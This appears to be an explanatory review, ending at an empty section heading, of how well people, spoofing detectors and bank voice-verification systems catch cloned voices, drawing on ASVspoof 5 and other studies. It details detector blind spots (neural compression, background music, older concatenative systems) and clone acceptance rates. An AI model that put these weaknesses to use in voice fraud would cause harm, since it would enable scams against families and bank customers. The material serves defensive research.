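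Much of the difference between the two experiments probably comes from the real recordings. Tang and Groh took theirs from separate interviews and podcasts, in which the same person can sound quite different. When they played two segments of one recording, listeners answered "same" 91% of the time. Barrington and colleagues' volunteers recorded all their answers through one web application, probably with the same microphone and in the same room. As with similarity scores, it is fairer to compare clones with a second real recording, and the experiments agree well when compared this way. In both, listeners accepted clones as the same speaker about 85% as often as real recordings, although one set of figures is for the median listener and the other is an average.

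An average also doesn't show how much individual clones vary. In Tang and Groh's data, 26% of the pairs with a clone of the right speaker were rejected by most listeners, and listeners were evenly split on another 16%. An impersonator who prepares a recording in advance could make several clones and use the best one, as López-Jareño and colleagues did when they made at least three clones of each voice and chose among them by consensus. The average acceptance rate may therefore understate the danger from prepared clips, though not from live conversion, which doesn't allow such selection.

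Accent is one feature that can expose a clone. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes experiments with cloned voices in which, independently of other features, differences in accent affected whether listeners thought two recordings were of the same person. Barrington and colleagues found that their most accurate listeners mentioned accents more often than the least accurate did.

### Listeners who know the speaker

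Most people in these experiments didn't know the voices. Listeners chose correctly in only about 22% of trials when Tang and Groh asked them to pick the first speaker's name from a list. Victims of a family-emergency scam, however, have heard the real speaker for years.

Evidence on whether knowing a speaker's voice helps people detect a clone is thin and contradictory. López-Jareño and colleagues found that listeners told real celebrity clips from clones with 76.7% accuracy for voices they said they knew and 73.9% for unfamiliar ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With 28 listeners, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The same researchers cite an earlier survey of 200 people that found a large benefit, with about 80% accuracy for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones. Gohsen and colleagues cite a contrary result, in which participants recognized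 a clone of a professor they knew as a clone in only 37% of cases.

Knowing a friend's voice is different from knowing a celebrity's public voice. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* describes an experiment with pairs of friends, in which 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. People who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Friends therefore seem to notice something that strangers miss. But these ratings of impressions don't show whether friends can tell a clone from the real speaker, because a clone that sounds slightly less trustworthy may still sound like the friend.

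Familiarity with a speaker can also mislead listeners. An article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes listeners who judged celebrity clones partly by their sense of the person instead of the voice alone. The article suggests that experience with a speaker may displace objective judgement. This could help listeners detect a clone that says something out of character, but it could also lead them to trust one that says what they would expect from the person.

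### Cloned voices in calls

At least one experiment came close to an actual scam. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes calls in the cloned voice of a relative or friend, from a number that the recipient trusted. In each of seven pairs of participants, one person volunteered a voice for cloning and the other received the call. The researchers found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive. Their analysis was qualitative, and the sample was too small to give a useful estimate of how often such calls succeed. The study also can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

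People who notice that a voice sounds odd don't necessarily act on it. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers replaced one interviewer's voice with a fairly poor fake during live conversations, and no participant showed any suspicion at the time. Afterwards, one said that the voice was obviously fake, and others said that it had sounded strange. One found the voice weird but trusted the interviewers enough to carry on. The trusted setting, with a real person also present, seems to have mattered more than how the voice sounded.

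Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, tested scam messages on 4,100 American adults. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, then said whether they would comply. The most effective message was a plea from a sister in distress, spoken in a cloned voice. 36% said they would or might comply with it, compared with 16.5% across all the scams. Participants heard a prepared recording, not their own sister's voice, so this wasn't a test of recognition. A donation appeal in an ordinary human voice did almost as well, at 33%, which suggests that the story accounts for much of the effect. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not people thought they were hearing AI.

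Heiding and colleagues' participants were also quick to suspect AI. They correctly identified synthetic callers about 70% of the time but recognized human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. The 70% figure alone overstates how well they could detect AI callers, because they called most voices artificial, including most of the human ones. A scam message probably arouses suspicion that has little to do with how the voice sounds.

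In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard 16 clips of scam scripts and correctly judged whether the voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time. Because the clips used just two generic AI voices and two human readers, the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general. Listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the scripts included the same "uh" and "um" for both the AI voices and the humans.

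People could be better or worse at detecting cloned voices on the telephone than in a laboratory. Laboratory listeners know they are judging voices, and Barrington and colleagues expect people on real calls to pay less attention and be easier to fool. A wrong answer also has no consequences for a laboratory listener, whereas a parent who wrongly hangs up may be abandoning a child in trouble. But a person on the telephone can ask questions and knows how the supposed caller normally talks.

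Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction makes people worse at telling cloned voices from real ones. Their 30 listeners judged newsreaders' voices, sometimes while watching digits on a screen and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 68% without the extra task and 66% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the distraction was mild, and 19 of the 30 found the double task no harder than listening alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people would do under severe stress, such as when a kidnapper is shouting orders at them.

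The length and style of speech also affect listeners' accuracy. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for clips of people reading aloud, 77% for unscripted speech and 83% for clips that combined the two. They sensibly suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. However, the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of length and style. In the identity experiment, longer clips also made listeners more likely to accept two voices as the same person. With live voice conversion, the impersonator's own hesitations and improvised answers would make the speech sound unscripted.

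### Practice and warnings

Practice helps a little. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Some of the gain may come from weaker players dropping out, since only 136 of the 1,768 were still playing by round 50. Players were also told the right answer after every clip, feedback that people don't get after an ordinary phone call.

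Listeners have improved less when they heard labelled examples without such feedback. Sun and colleagues and *The Voiceprint Fallacy* both describe an experiment in which 529 English- and Mandarin-speaking listeners were about 73% accurate, and Sun and colleagues report that hearing examples beforehand improved accuracy only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Their d′ for human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54. For a listener with no bias toward either answer, that is equivalent to going from about 58% to 61% correct, and the difference could be due to chance.

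The training had a clearer effect on which answer the listeners favoured. They leaned towards "human" before it and towards "AI" afterwards. Yang and colleagues note that two-thirds of the clips were synthetic, so participants may have learned to expect more of them. Alternatively, the training may have made listeners sensitive to a difference between human and synthetic speech that they couldn't yet use in their answers. Recordings of brain activity give this some support, because the listeners' brains responded differently to the two kinds of speech after the training but not before.

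General experience with AI does not seem to help much. Heiding and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were no better at recognizing synthetic voices than people who had never used it. In the game, players who rated themselves as computing experts scored about 4 percentage points higher than the rest.

Telling people to be suspicious of voices can also make them doubt genuine callers. Someone with the error rates from the 2026 game would wrongly doubt 36 of every 100. A warning about a particular call could be more useful because it can draw on information other than the sound of the voice. In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2024) tested spoken warnings before calls with 36 blind and 36 sighted people and concluded that people do heed them. Their calls didn't use cloned voices, so it remains uncertain whether people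 would heed a warning when the caller sounds like a frightened relative.

In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people who had experienced deepfake scams. The interviewees had relied on familiar voices and the social situation instead of checking who was calling. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw only one immediate defence, agreeing with family and friends on a code word that a scammer couldn't easily guess. A code word works however good the clone is, as long as the person answering remembers to ask for it.

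## How spoofing detectors work and what the ASVspoof challenges found

Automatic detectors can pick up traces of synthesis that listeners miss, as the detector in Müller and Choong's game did. Much of what researchers know about such detectors comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that Wang and colleagues help to run. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification.

### From sound wave to score

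A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Detectors usually work with 16,000 of these numbers per second of sound. The two baseline detectors that Wang and colleagues supplied for the latest challenge take in four seconds at a time, or 64,000 numbers.

In most of the best current detectors, a large speech model turns the sound wave into features, which are measurements that make detecting fake speech easier. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of unlabelled audio, hiding parts of each recording for it to work out from the rest. To do this well, the model has to represent how human speech normally sounds and how one sound leads into the next. Widely used examples include wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and XLS-R. The large version of wav2vec 2.0 produces a list of 1,024 numbers for every fiftieth of a second, so four seconds of sound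 become about 200 lists.

A much smaller classifier then combines the lists from the whole clip into one number, the score. The classifier can be simple because the speech model does most of the processing. Some teams in the latest challenge used a multilayer perceptron, one of the most basic neural networks. Others used AASIST, which compares different moments and frequency bands within a clip and gives the most weight to the comparisons that best separate genuine from spoofed speech.

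Developers train the detector on clips labelled "genuine" or "spoofed", adjusting the classifier, and usually the speech model too, until genuine clips get higher scores than spoofed ones. In use, the operator treats a clip as genuine if its score is above a chosen threshold.

Sun and colleagues describe several traces that the detector could use, though nobody programs it to look for them. Most speech generators end with a vocoder, which turns an intermediate description of speech into a sound wave. Neural vocoders leave faint, regular patterns in the sound. Other traces concern pronunciation. In human speech, a consonant slightly shifts the pitch of the vowel after it. In an experiment that Sun and colleagues summarize, text-to-speech models reproduced this shift in common words but not in rare ones, which suggests that they had memorized how particular words sound.

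Older detectors relied on features that engineers had designed by hand. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, compared several generations of detectors on the same Mandarin clips:

| Detector | What the classifier receives | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LFCC with a Gaussian mixture model | Hand-designed summary of the frequencies | 12.43% |
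| ResNet34 | Picture of the frequencies over time | 3.21% |
| RawNet2 | Sound wave | 2.14% |
| AASIST alone | Sound wave | 1.37% |
| AASIST with XLS-R | Features from a pre-trained speech model | 0.83% |

Pre-training helps because labelled spoofed speech is scarce compared with ordinary recordings. Hong and colleagues trained their detectors on about 40 hours of labelled speech, whereas XLS-R had been pre-trained on 436,000 hours. However, the error rates in the table make the detectors look more accurate than they are, because the test clips came from the same three cloning systems as the training clips. The best detector did far worse on clips from other systems.

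Developers also distort some of the training clips with noise, echoes and compression, so that the detector doesn't depend on traces that a poor connection would destroy. When Hong and colleagues added noise at a tenth of the speech's power to the test clips, the best detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. After they retrained it with distorted clips, the rate on noisy speech was 2.55%.

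### What each ASVspoof challenge added

The organisers started the series after a conference session on spoofing in 2013. In each challenge, they give every team the same training clips, then collect the teams' scores for a set of clips whose labels only the organisers know. This makes the results directly comparable. Wang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues describe how the tests have changed:

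| Challenge | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 2015 | A shared test of text-to-speech and voice conversion, with about 260,000 clips made before neural speech generators were common |
| 2017 | Replay attacks, in which an impostor plays a recording of the real speaker through a loudspeaker |
| 2019 | Speech from neural networks, and a measure that scores a detector together with a verification system |
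| 2021 | The effects of phone transmission and compression, and a separate task for deepfakes |
| ASVspoof 5 | Recordings made by volunteers on their own equipment, neural audio compression, and attacks designed to fool detectors |

Sun and colleagues warn that detectors can exploit quirks of a shared test collection that don't help with real recordings. Before ASVspoof 5, the organisers mostly used speech from about 100 people in studio conditions, so there was little natural variation to prevent this.

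### The design of ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof 5 took place in 2024, and Wang and colleagues published the full results, covering 53 teams, in January 2026. The genuine speech comes from nearly 2,000 volunteers who read English audiobooks aloud, each using their own microphone in their own room. The training set contains 18,797 genuine and 163,560 spoofed clips from 400 speakers. The evaluation set for stand-alone detectors contains 138,688 genuine and 542,086 spoofed clips from 737 other speakers. It includes 16 kinds of attack, none of which appears in the training set.

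Wang and colleagues made the attacks harder than in earlier challenges by letting contributors test and adjust their systems first. One group of contributors built text-to-speech systems, and the organisers used the output to train a verification system and several detectors. A second group then built voice-cloning systems, tested their clones against the verification system and the detectors, and adjusted the cloning systems to fool both. They used the adjusted systems to clone the voices of new speakers for the challenge. In earlier challenges, the organisers had only checked that the attacks fooled a verification system.

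The organisers also compressed some of the genuine and spoofed clips, as happens on phone lines and the internet. They trimmed the silence from both ends of each clip so that a detector couldn't use the length of the silence as a clue.

The challenge had a closed condition, in which teams could train a detector only on the challenge's own data, and an open condition, in which they could also use outside data and pre-trained speech models. The open condition is closer to practice, since a company building a detector would use whatever helps. But it makes detectors harder to compare, because a team may do well due to a better speech model rather than a better method. The speech model may also have been trained on recordings of the test speakers, so the organisers banned models whose training data overlapped with the evaluation set, including those trained on Libri-Light, a large collection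 of audiobook recordings.

### Putting a cost on errors

To rank the stand-alone detectors, Wang and colleagues combined the two error rates into a cost:

cost = β × false rejection rate + false acceptance rate

The weight β depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common spoofed speech is. The organisers assumed that accepting a spoofed clip does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine one, and that 5% of clips are spoofed, or 19 genuine clips for every spoofed one. The 19-to-1 ratio outweighs the tenfold difference in harm, so β is 19/10, or 1.90.

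Suppose a detector rejects 5% of genuine clips and accepts 10% of spoofed ones. Its cost is 1.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.195. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1, because it rejects no genuine clips and accepts all the spoofed ones. A cost close to 1 therefore means a detector is hardly better than no detector.

The organisers ranked each entry by its error score at the best possible threshold, which they could find only because they knew which recordings were fake. Several leading entries, including the winner of the open condition, would have done very badly at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance.

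### The results for stand-alone detectors

The scores come from the summary that Wang and colleagues published in 2024:

| Detector | Condition | Cost | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 baseline | Closed | 0.827 | 36.0% |
| AASIST baseline | Closed | 0.711 | 29.1% |
| Best entry | Closed | 0.244 | 8.6% |
| Best entry | Open | 0.075 | 2.6% |

RawNet2 and AASIST had performed well in earlier challenges, so their high error rates show how much harder this one was. The organisers think the varied recording conditions and the stronger attacks both contributed.

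The best detection cost in the open condition was less than a third of the best in the closed condition. A team from ParallelChain Lab entered both conditions without a pre-trained speech model and got a detection cost of 0.266 in each, which ranked second in the closed condition but 26th out of 34 in the open one. The top five teams in the open condition all used wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, which are pre-trained speech models.

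Most leading entries were also ensembles, which combine the scores of several detectors. The winner of the open condition averaged the scores of six. The best entry known to use a single detector had a cost of 0.150, twice the winner's, and an equal error rate of 5.6%. A company checking many calls at once might prefer the single detector, since running six takes more computing power. A deployed product may therefore not match the winner's score on these clips.

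The players in Müller and Choong's game also found the ASVspoof 5 attacks much easier to spot than clips from commercial services. A detector's low error rate on these attacks is weak evidence that it can detect newer ones, although fake voices that are harder for people to spot aren't necessarily harder for software.

### Which attacks and conditions were hard

The hardest attack to detect in the closed condition was MaryTTS, an older concatenative system that builds sentences by joining short pieces of recorded speech. According to Sun and colleagues, listeners can often hear the joins in such speech. Yet detectors performed worse on MaryTTS than on modern zero-shot systems, two of which were the easiest attacks to detect.

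This is probably because all eight attacks in the training set came from neural text-to-speech systems, so a detector could do well in training by learning to recognize the traces that neural networks leave. MaryTTS joins pieces of recorded human speech, so its output has no such traces. Wang and colleagues conclude more generally that the detectors were too closely adapted to the kinds of attack in their training data. Different entries also did best against different attacks.

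In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect. The hardest was YourTTS, a zero-shot cloning system from 2022 that anyone could download ready-made. Its detection cost was 0.33, more than four times the winner's cost across all attacks. XTTS, a later system by some of the same developers, was one of the two easiest attacks in the closed condition. A cloning system's age is therefore a poor guide to how easily a detector will catch it, and testing only the latest systems could miss a serious weakness.

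Some attacks included adversarial changes to the sound, which generally made them harder to detect, although pre-trained models greatly reduced this effect.

Detectors in both conditions struggled with clips compressed by a neural network. The organisers used Encodec, which turns sound into a compact series of codes and then reconstructs the sound from them. In the closed condition, the best detector had a cost of 0.35 on these clips, and the second-best had 0.55. In the open condition, the top three were below 0.2, but the median for the better half of the entries was 0.26, compared with less than 0.2 for every kind of ordinary compression. Phone-quality sound, which leaves out the higher frequencies, was harder for detectors than other ordinary compression.

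Neural compression makes spoofed speech harder to detect because it makes genuine speech more like synthetic speech. VALL-E, for example, predicts Encodec codes, which Encodec then turns into sound. A genuine recording compressed with Encodec goes through the same final step as a VALL-E clone and may carry similar traces. The organisers still count it as genuine because they define spoofed speech as speech produced by text-to-speech or voice conversion. Wang and colleagues add that neural networks used to clean up recordings might leave similar traces. If phone and video-call services adopt such technology, a detector that relies on signs of neural processing could reject many genuine callers.

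### Why a clone passes speaker verification

A speaker-verification system compares the speaker embeddings of the enrolment recording and the new call, and a voice clone imitates the features that these embeddings represent. Many cloning models even use speaker embeddings of their own, which represent much the same features. Developers train the verification system on recordings of thousands of people to distinguish one person's voice from another's. They then set the threshold so that it rejects other people, who nearly always have noticeably different voices. This process does not teach the system to distinguish a human voice from a synthetic copy.

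Wang and colleagues tested ECAPA-TDNN, a common type of verification system. Its equal error rate was 5% when the impostors were other people speaking in their own voices, and much higher when the impostors were spoofed copies of the customer's voice. The scores of copies and real customers overlap heavily, so a stricter threshold would not solve this.

Recent experiments have measured how often speaker verification systems accept cloned speech. Hong and colleagues trained an ECAPA-TDNN system and set its threshold so that it accepted another person's natural voice only once in 10,000 attempts. They then trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers.

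| Cloning system | Type | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Hong and colleagues say that two genuine recordings of one person typically have a similarity between 0.6 and 0.8. The average Bert-VITS2 clone's similarity is well within that range, so no threshold could reject most of these clones without also rejecting many real customers.

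Their experiment is limited evidence about banks. The abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the researchers themselves trained the one they describe, and a bank's system may be better or worse. Twenty minutes is also far more speech than a fraudster would get from a voicemail greeting, although many people have that much online. The acceptance rates therefore don't show how well a clone made from a few seconds of speech would do.

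*Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) shows how much a verification system's threshold affects its acceptance of imitated voices. The system had an equal error rate of 1.0% on real speakers, but at the threshold that gave this rate, it accepted 51.7% of imitations. At a more lenient threshold, where it accepted 5% of other people's natural voices, it accepted 89.1% of imitations. An operator who relaxes the threshold so that fewer customers have to try again may therefore expect false acceptances to rise by only 4 percentage points, although the acceptance rate for imitations rises by 37.

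### Combining verification with detection

To stop voice clones, a service therefore needs both a verification system and a detector. The second task in ASVspoof 5 tested such combinations on clips made to sound like telephone calls.

Teams can combine the voice-matching system and the spoofing detector in several ways. The simplest is to give each system its own threshold and accept only callers who pass both. Teams can also merge the two scores into one. A plain average is risky because a good clone matches the real voice closely, and that high score can make up for a poor one from the detector. One leading team avoided this by using the lower of the two scores.

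Another team raised the detector's score to the power of 1,000 and multiplied the result by the verification score. For scores between 0 and 1, this gives the detector something close to a veto. A detector score of 0.9999 becomes about 0.90 and barely affects the outcome, but a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.00004, which no voice match can offset. The organisers trained a single model to do both jobs for one of their baselines, but the leading teams all combined separate systems.

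The organisers scored the combinations with a cost that includes all three kinds of error:

cost = 1.58 × false rejection rate + 0.16 × false acceptance rate for other people + 0.84 × false acceptance rate for spoofed speech

The weight for spoofed speech is about five times the weight for other people because the organisers assumed spoofed calls would be about five times as common as calls from impostors using their own voices. As before, a system that accepts everyone has a cost of 1. A system that rejects 3% of real customers and accepts 1% of other people and 3% of clones has a cost of 0.047 + 0.002 + 0.025, or about 0.074.

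Wang and colleagues reported a best cost of 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.076 in the open one. The organisers' verification system had a cost of 0.69 without a detector and 0.68 with their AASIST baseline. Adding a detector therefore gives little protection if it recognises the attacks poorly.

The leading teams put most of their effort into detection, combining one or two verification systems with 3 to 12 detectors. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that improving detection would help more than improving verification. This fits the evidence that verification systems already reject most natural voices of other people and fail mainly on copies.

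### What banks have done about voice login

Banks adopted voice verification because customers were already calling them. A bank could check a customer's identity on the same call, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024), a publication of the American Bankers Association. Customers don't have to remember a password, and the check can run while they explain what they want.

Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes how a reporter named Cox used AI-generated speech to get past a bank's voice check in early 2023. At the time, several American and European banks used voice verification to speed up telephone logins. The case showed that the problem existed outside the laboratory, but a single success doesn't show how often such an attack would work, and Cox had the advantage of knowing the account holder's other details.

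Some banks continued to adopt voice verification. Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* reports that in May 2024 the bank announced it would spend more than €34 million on its telephone and customer-record systems. The plans included voice verification, which the bank expected to improve protection against fraud and shorten waiting times. Both benefits are plausible if voice verification replaces a few questions about a customer's date of birth and address, since a fraudster can often buy or look up the answers. But it may be no better than those questions at stopping a caller who has a good voice clone.

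In July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called relying on voiceprints "a crazy thing to still be doing" and said that AI had "fully defeated" them. Senapati's *From Voice to Device Biometrics* quotes the first remark on the website of a company that sells banks other ways to identify customers. The acceptance rates above support Altman's claim if a voiceprint is the only check and the attacker has enough recorded speech. A voiceprint can still be useful as one check among several, because it stops nearly all impostors who use their own voices.

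The practice continued in 2026. In February, *Banks Are Wrong* (2026), a post on the scam blog Scamicide, criticized many banks for still offering voice verification and describing it as safe, though its "many" isn't based on a count. In October, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026) reported that banks were using countermeasures against attempts to access accounts with cloned voices.

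Banks can respond by adding checks instead of abandoning the voiceprint. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that bankers acknowledge the threat from cloning and are working on "stepped-up verification", in which a customer must provide further proof of identity. Hong and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese online bank WeBank, recommend combining voice checks with other factors. For example, requiring confirmation in the bank's app would stop a caller who had only a perfect copy of the customer's voice.

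A bank can also run a spoofing detector on its calls, but the challenge's cost formula may not fit its situation. ABA Banking Journal (2026) cites data from around 2024 in which about one banking call in 750 looked potentially fraudulent. The share with cloned voices must have been smaller, since much telephone fraud involves no cloning. Even if all of those calls were spoofed, there would be 749 genuine calls for each spoofed one, and β would be about 75 instead of 1.90. With that weight, the winner of the open condition would have a cost of nearly 2 at its equal-error threshold, twice the cost of accepting every call. The bank would have to choose a much more lenient threshold and miss more clones, or make false rejections less burdensome for genuine customers.

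## Why detectors lose accuracy on recordings from outside the challenges

A good result in a challenge shows that a detector works on that challenge's recordings. To see how far such results carry over, Wang and colleagues asked the five best teams in the open condition of ASVspoof 5 to run the same detectors on other collections. Every team except the winner agreed. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed clips and gave these equal error rates:

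| Source of the clips | Second place | Third place | Fourth place | Fifth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone transmission | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

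The detectors had error rates of 3% to 4% on the challenge's own clips, but above 10% almost everywhere else. No detector was clearly the best. The one that placed fifth did worst on the 2019 clips and best on In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings from the internet.

Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors adapt too closely to the acoustics of their training recordings, as well as to the kinds of attack. More advanced fakes can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because the 2015 clips date from before neural speech generators were common.

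### Tests on recordings from the internet

Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) gave an early warning of this problem in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*. They built a dataset called In-the-Wild from 219 video and audio files openly presented as deepfakes of English-speaking politicians and celebrities, such as Donald Trump reading Star Wars. For each of the 58 people, they also collected genuine speech with similar background noise, emotion and length. The dataset contains 17.2 hours of fake speech and 20.7 hours of genuine speech.

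"Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?" reports results for twelve kinds of detector trained on ASVspoof 2019. The detector that did best on the challenge's own test had an equal error rate of 1.2% there, but 37% on In-the-Wild, a set of recordings from outside the challenge. No detector got below about 34% on In-the-Wild, where guessing would give 50%. One version had an error rate of 91%, so it usually gave fakes higher scores than genuine clips. It had evidently learned to use a real difference between fake and genuine clips that was reversed in the new recordings.

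Detectors built on pre-trained speech models later did much better on In-the-Wild, but this success did not extend to a newer collection. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, gathered 28 hours of speech by 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages. All eleven detectors that they tested had equal error rates between 40% and 50% on it. Five of them show the pattern:

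| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 6.0% | 44.9% | 47.6% |
| AASIST | 1.9% | 52.1% | 41.9% |
| AASIST with XLS-R | 0.15% | 7.3% | 49.4% |
| ML_SSLFG, also built on a pre-trained speech model | 0.45% | 5.1% | 40.5% |
| ALLM4ADD, an audio language model | 0.43% | 27.0% | 43.7% |

The make-up of ML-ITW may account for part of these errors. Most of its YouTube clips are genuine (5,948 of 6,479), while most of its clips from the Chinese platform Douyin are fake (1,149 of 1,331). If a detector reacts to the way a platform compresses sound, this imbalance could make it look much worse than it would on an even mix. Some labels are also uncertain, because Li and colleagues counted a clip as fake if its source said so or if the words clearly didn't fit the person. Under the second condition, a recording of a skilled human mimic could have been labeled fake.

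In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 56.5 hours of audio that people had questioned. It came from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where journalists, and later the public, could submit suspicious material. The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine clip. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AASIST fell from 1.00 on ASVspoof 2019 to 0.43 on the new recordings, RawNet2 from 0.99 to 0.53, and a detector built on a pre-trained speech model from 1.00 to 0.58.

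These recordings are probably harder to classify than the average clip online, because users tended to submit what they couldn't judge themselves. The best commercial detector classified 89% of the audio correctly, but the labelling favoured commercial detectors. When the labelling team couldn't trace a recording to a reliable source, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

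In *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud*, Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2026) ran the test closest to real fraud. They collected 352 fraudulent videos, including scam advertisements, and 590 genuine clips, covering 327 people in all. Detectors trained on the standard collections again did poorly. Scammers published the fraudulent videos for a large audience, so the test does not cover private calls that imitate the voice of a relative or a manager.

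### Newer generators

If unfamiliar generators cause many of the errors, training on more recent fakes should reduce them. Wang and colleagues trained the same detector design on different editions of ASVspoof and tested it on DFADD, a collection of fakes from diffusion models and similar generators, which produce speech by gradually turning noise into sound. The equal error rate was 15.9% after training on ASVspoof 2019 and 1.5% after training on ASVspoof 5. The later edition also has more speakers and more varied recordings, so its newer generators may not account for all of the improvement. *AUDDT*, a comparison of detection datasets, reports that a widely used detector did well on conventional fakes and much worse on high-quality ones from diffusion models.

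In *XMAD-Bench*, Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues (2025) compared how well detectors handle familiar and unfamiliar generators, using 669 hours of speech in seven languages. They trained a separate set of detectors for each language and tested each detector twice. The first test used new speakers but the same generators and source of genuine speech as in training. The second also changed the generators and the source of genuine speech. A detector based on wav2vec 2.0 had an equal error rate of at most 0.01% on the first test in every language, but on the second its rate ranged from 3.7% in German to 35.7% in Russian.

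The second test changes two things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the generators. It does show that a near-perfect score on familiar generators predicts little about accuracy elsewhere, and how much the choice of detector matters. A detector based on the speech recognizer Whisper had an error rate of only 2.2% in Russian, but 16.4% in German.

Test collections also lag behind the generators. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that ASVspoof 2021, In-the-Wild and Deepfake-Eval-2024 contain no speech from the recent generators Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS. XMAD-Bench includes MeloTTS speech in Mandarin and Spanish. The 2026 paper also notes that most detection research uses neutral speech read aloud, and its authors know of no systematic study of emotional fakes from the newest generators. This gap matters because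 distress scams rely on emotional speech.

### Compression, telephone channels and background sound

A cloned voice in a phone scam passes through a codec and a telephone network before anyone can check it. If the impersonator plays the clone through a loudspeaker, the room and the microphone also change the sound. These steps can hide the traces a detector uses, or add new ones.

In *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, Dar and Ross (2026) took two detectors trained on the 2019 challenge and tested them, without retraining, on clips from 2021 with telephone and compression effects. AASIST's equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 17.39%, and RawNet2's rose from 4.11% to 12.41%. AASIST was more accurate than RawNet2 on clean speech but less accurate on telephone speech, so a telephone service that chooses a detector by its results on clean speech can end up buying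 the less accurate one for its calls.

*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) argues that detectors fail in practice mainly because researchers train them on raw synthetic speech instead of speech that has passed through a communication channel. In its experiments, data and methods designed around such channels improved detection accuracy by 39% in realistic laboratory conditions and by 57% on a real-world benchmark, and better data helped more than a larger model. These results are strong evidence that channels matter in phone calls, but they don't explain the failures on collections that differ in other ways.

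Background sound also makes detectors less accurate. After Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on part of their own collection, accuracy was about 8% lower on clips with background noise and 18% lower on clips with music. Music mainly caused the detectors to miss fakes. People who make fake videos can easily add music, and many do, but it would be out of place in a faked call from a chief executive.

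Wang and colleagues warned that neural processing could make genuine speech look fake, and the detector in *AUDDT* often rejected genuine speech that had passed through a neural codec or an enhancement program. Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Real?*, found the same problem with software that restores damaged recordings or changes the quality of a voice. They propose replacing the two labels "genuine" and "spoofed" with four, so that a detector learns separately whether someone processed a recording and whether the speech is synthetic. In their tests, this made detectors more robust to harmless processing.

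A test with only one kind of genuine speech would miss cases where a detector labels other kinds of genuine speech as fake. Kwok, Yip and colleagues therefore recommend combining the results from several kinds of genuine speech, in addition to varying the fakes (*Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, 2025).

### Language

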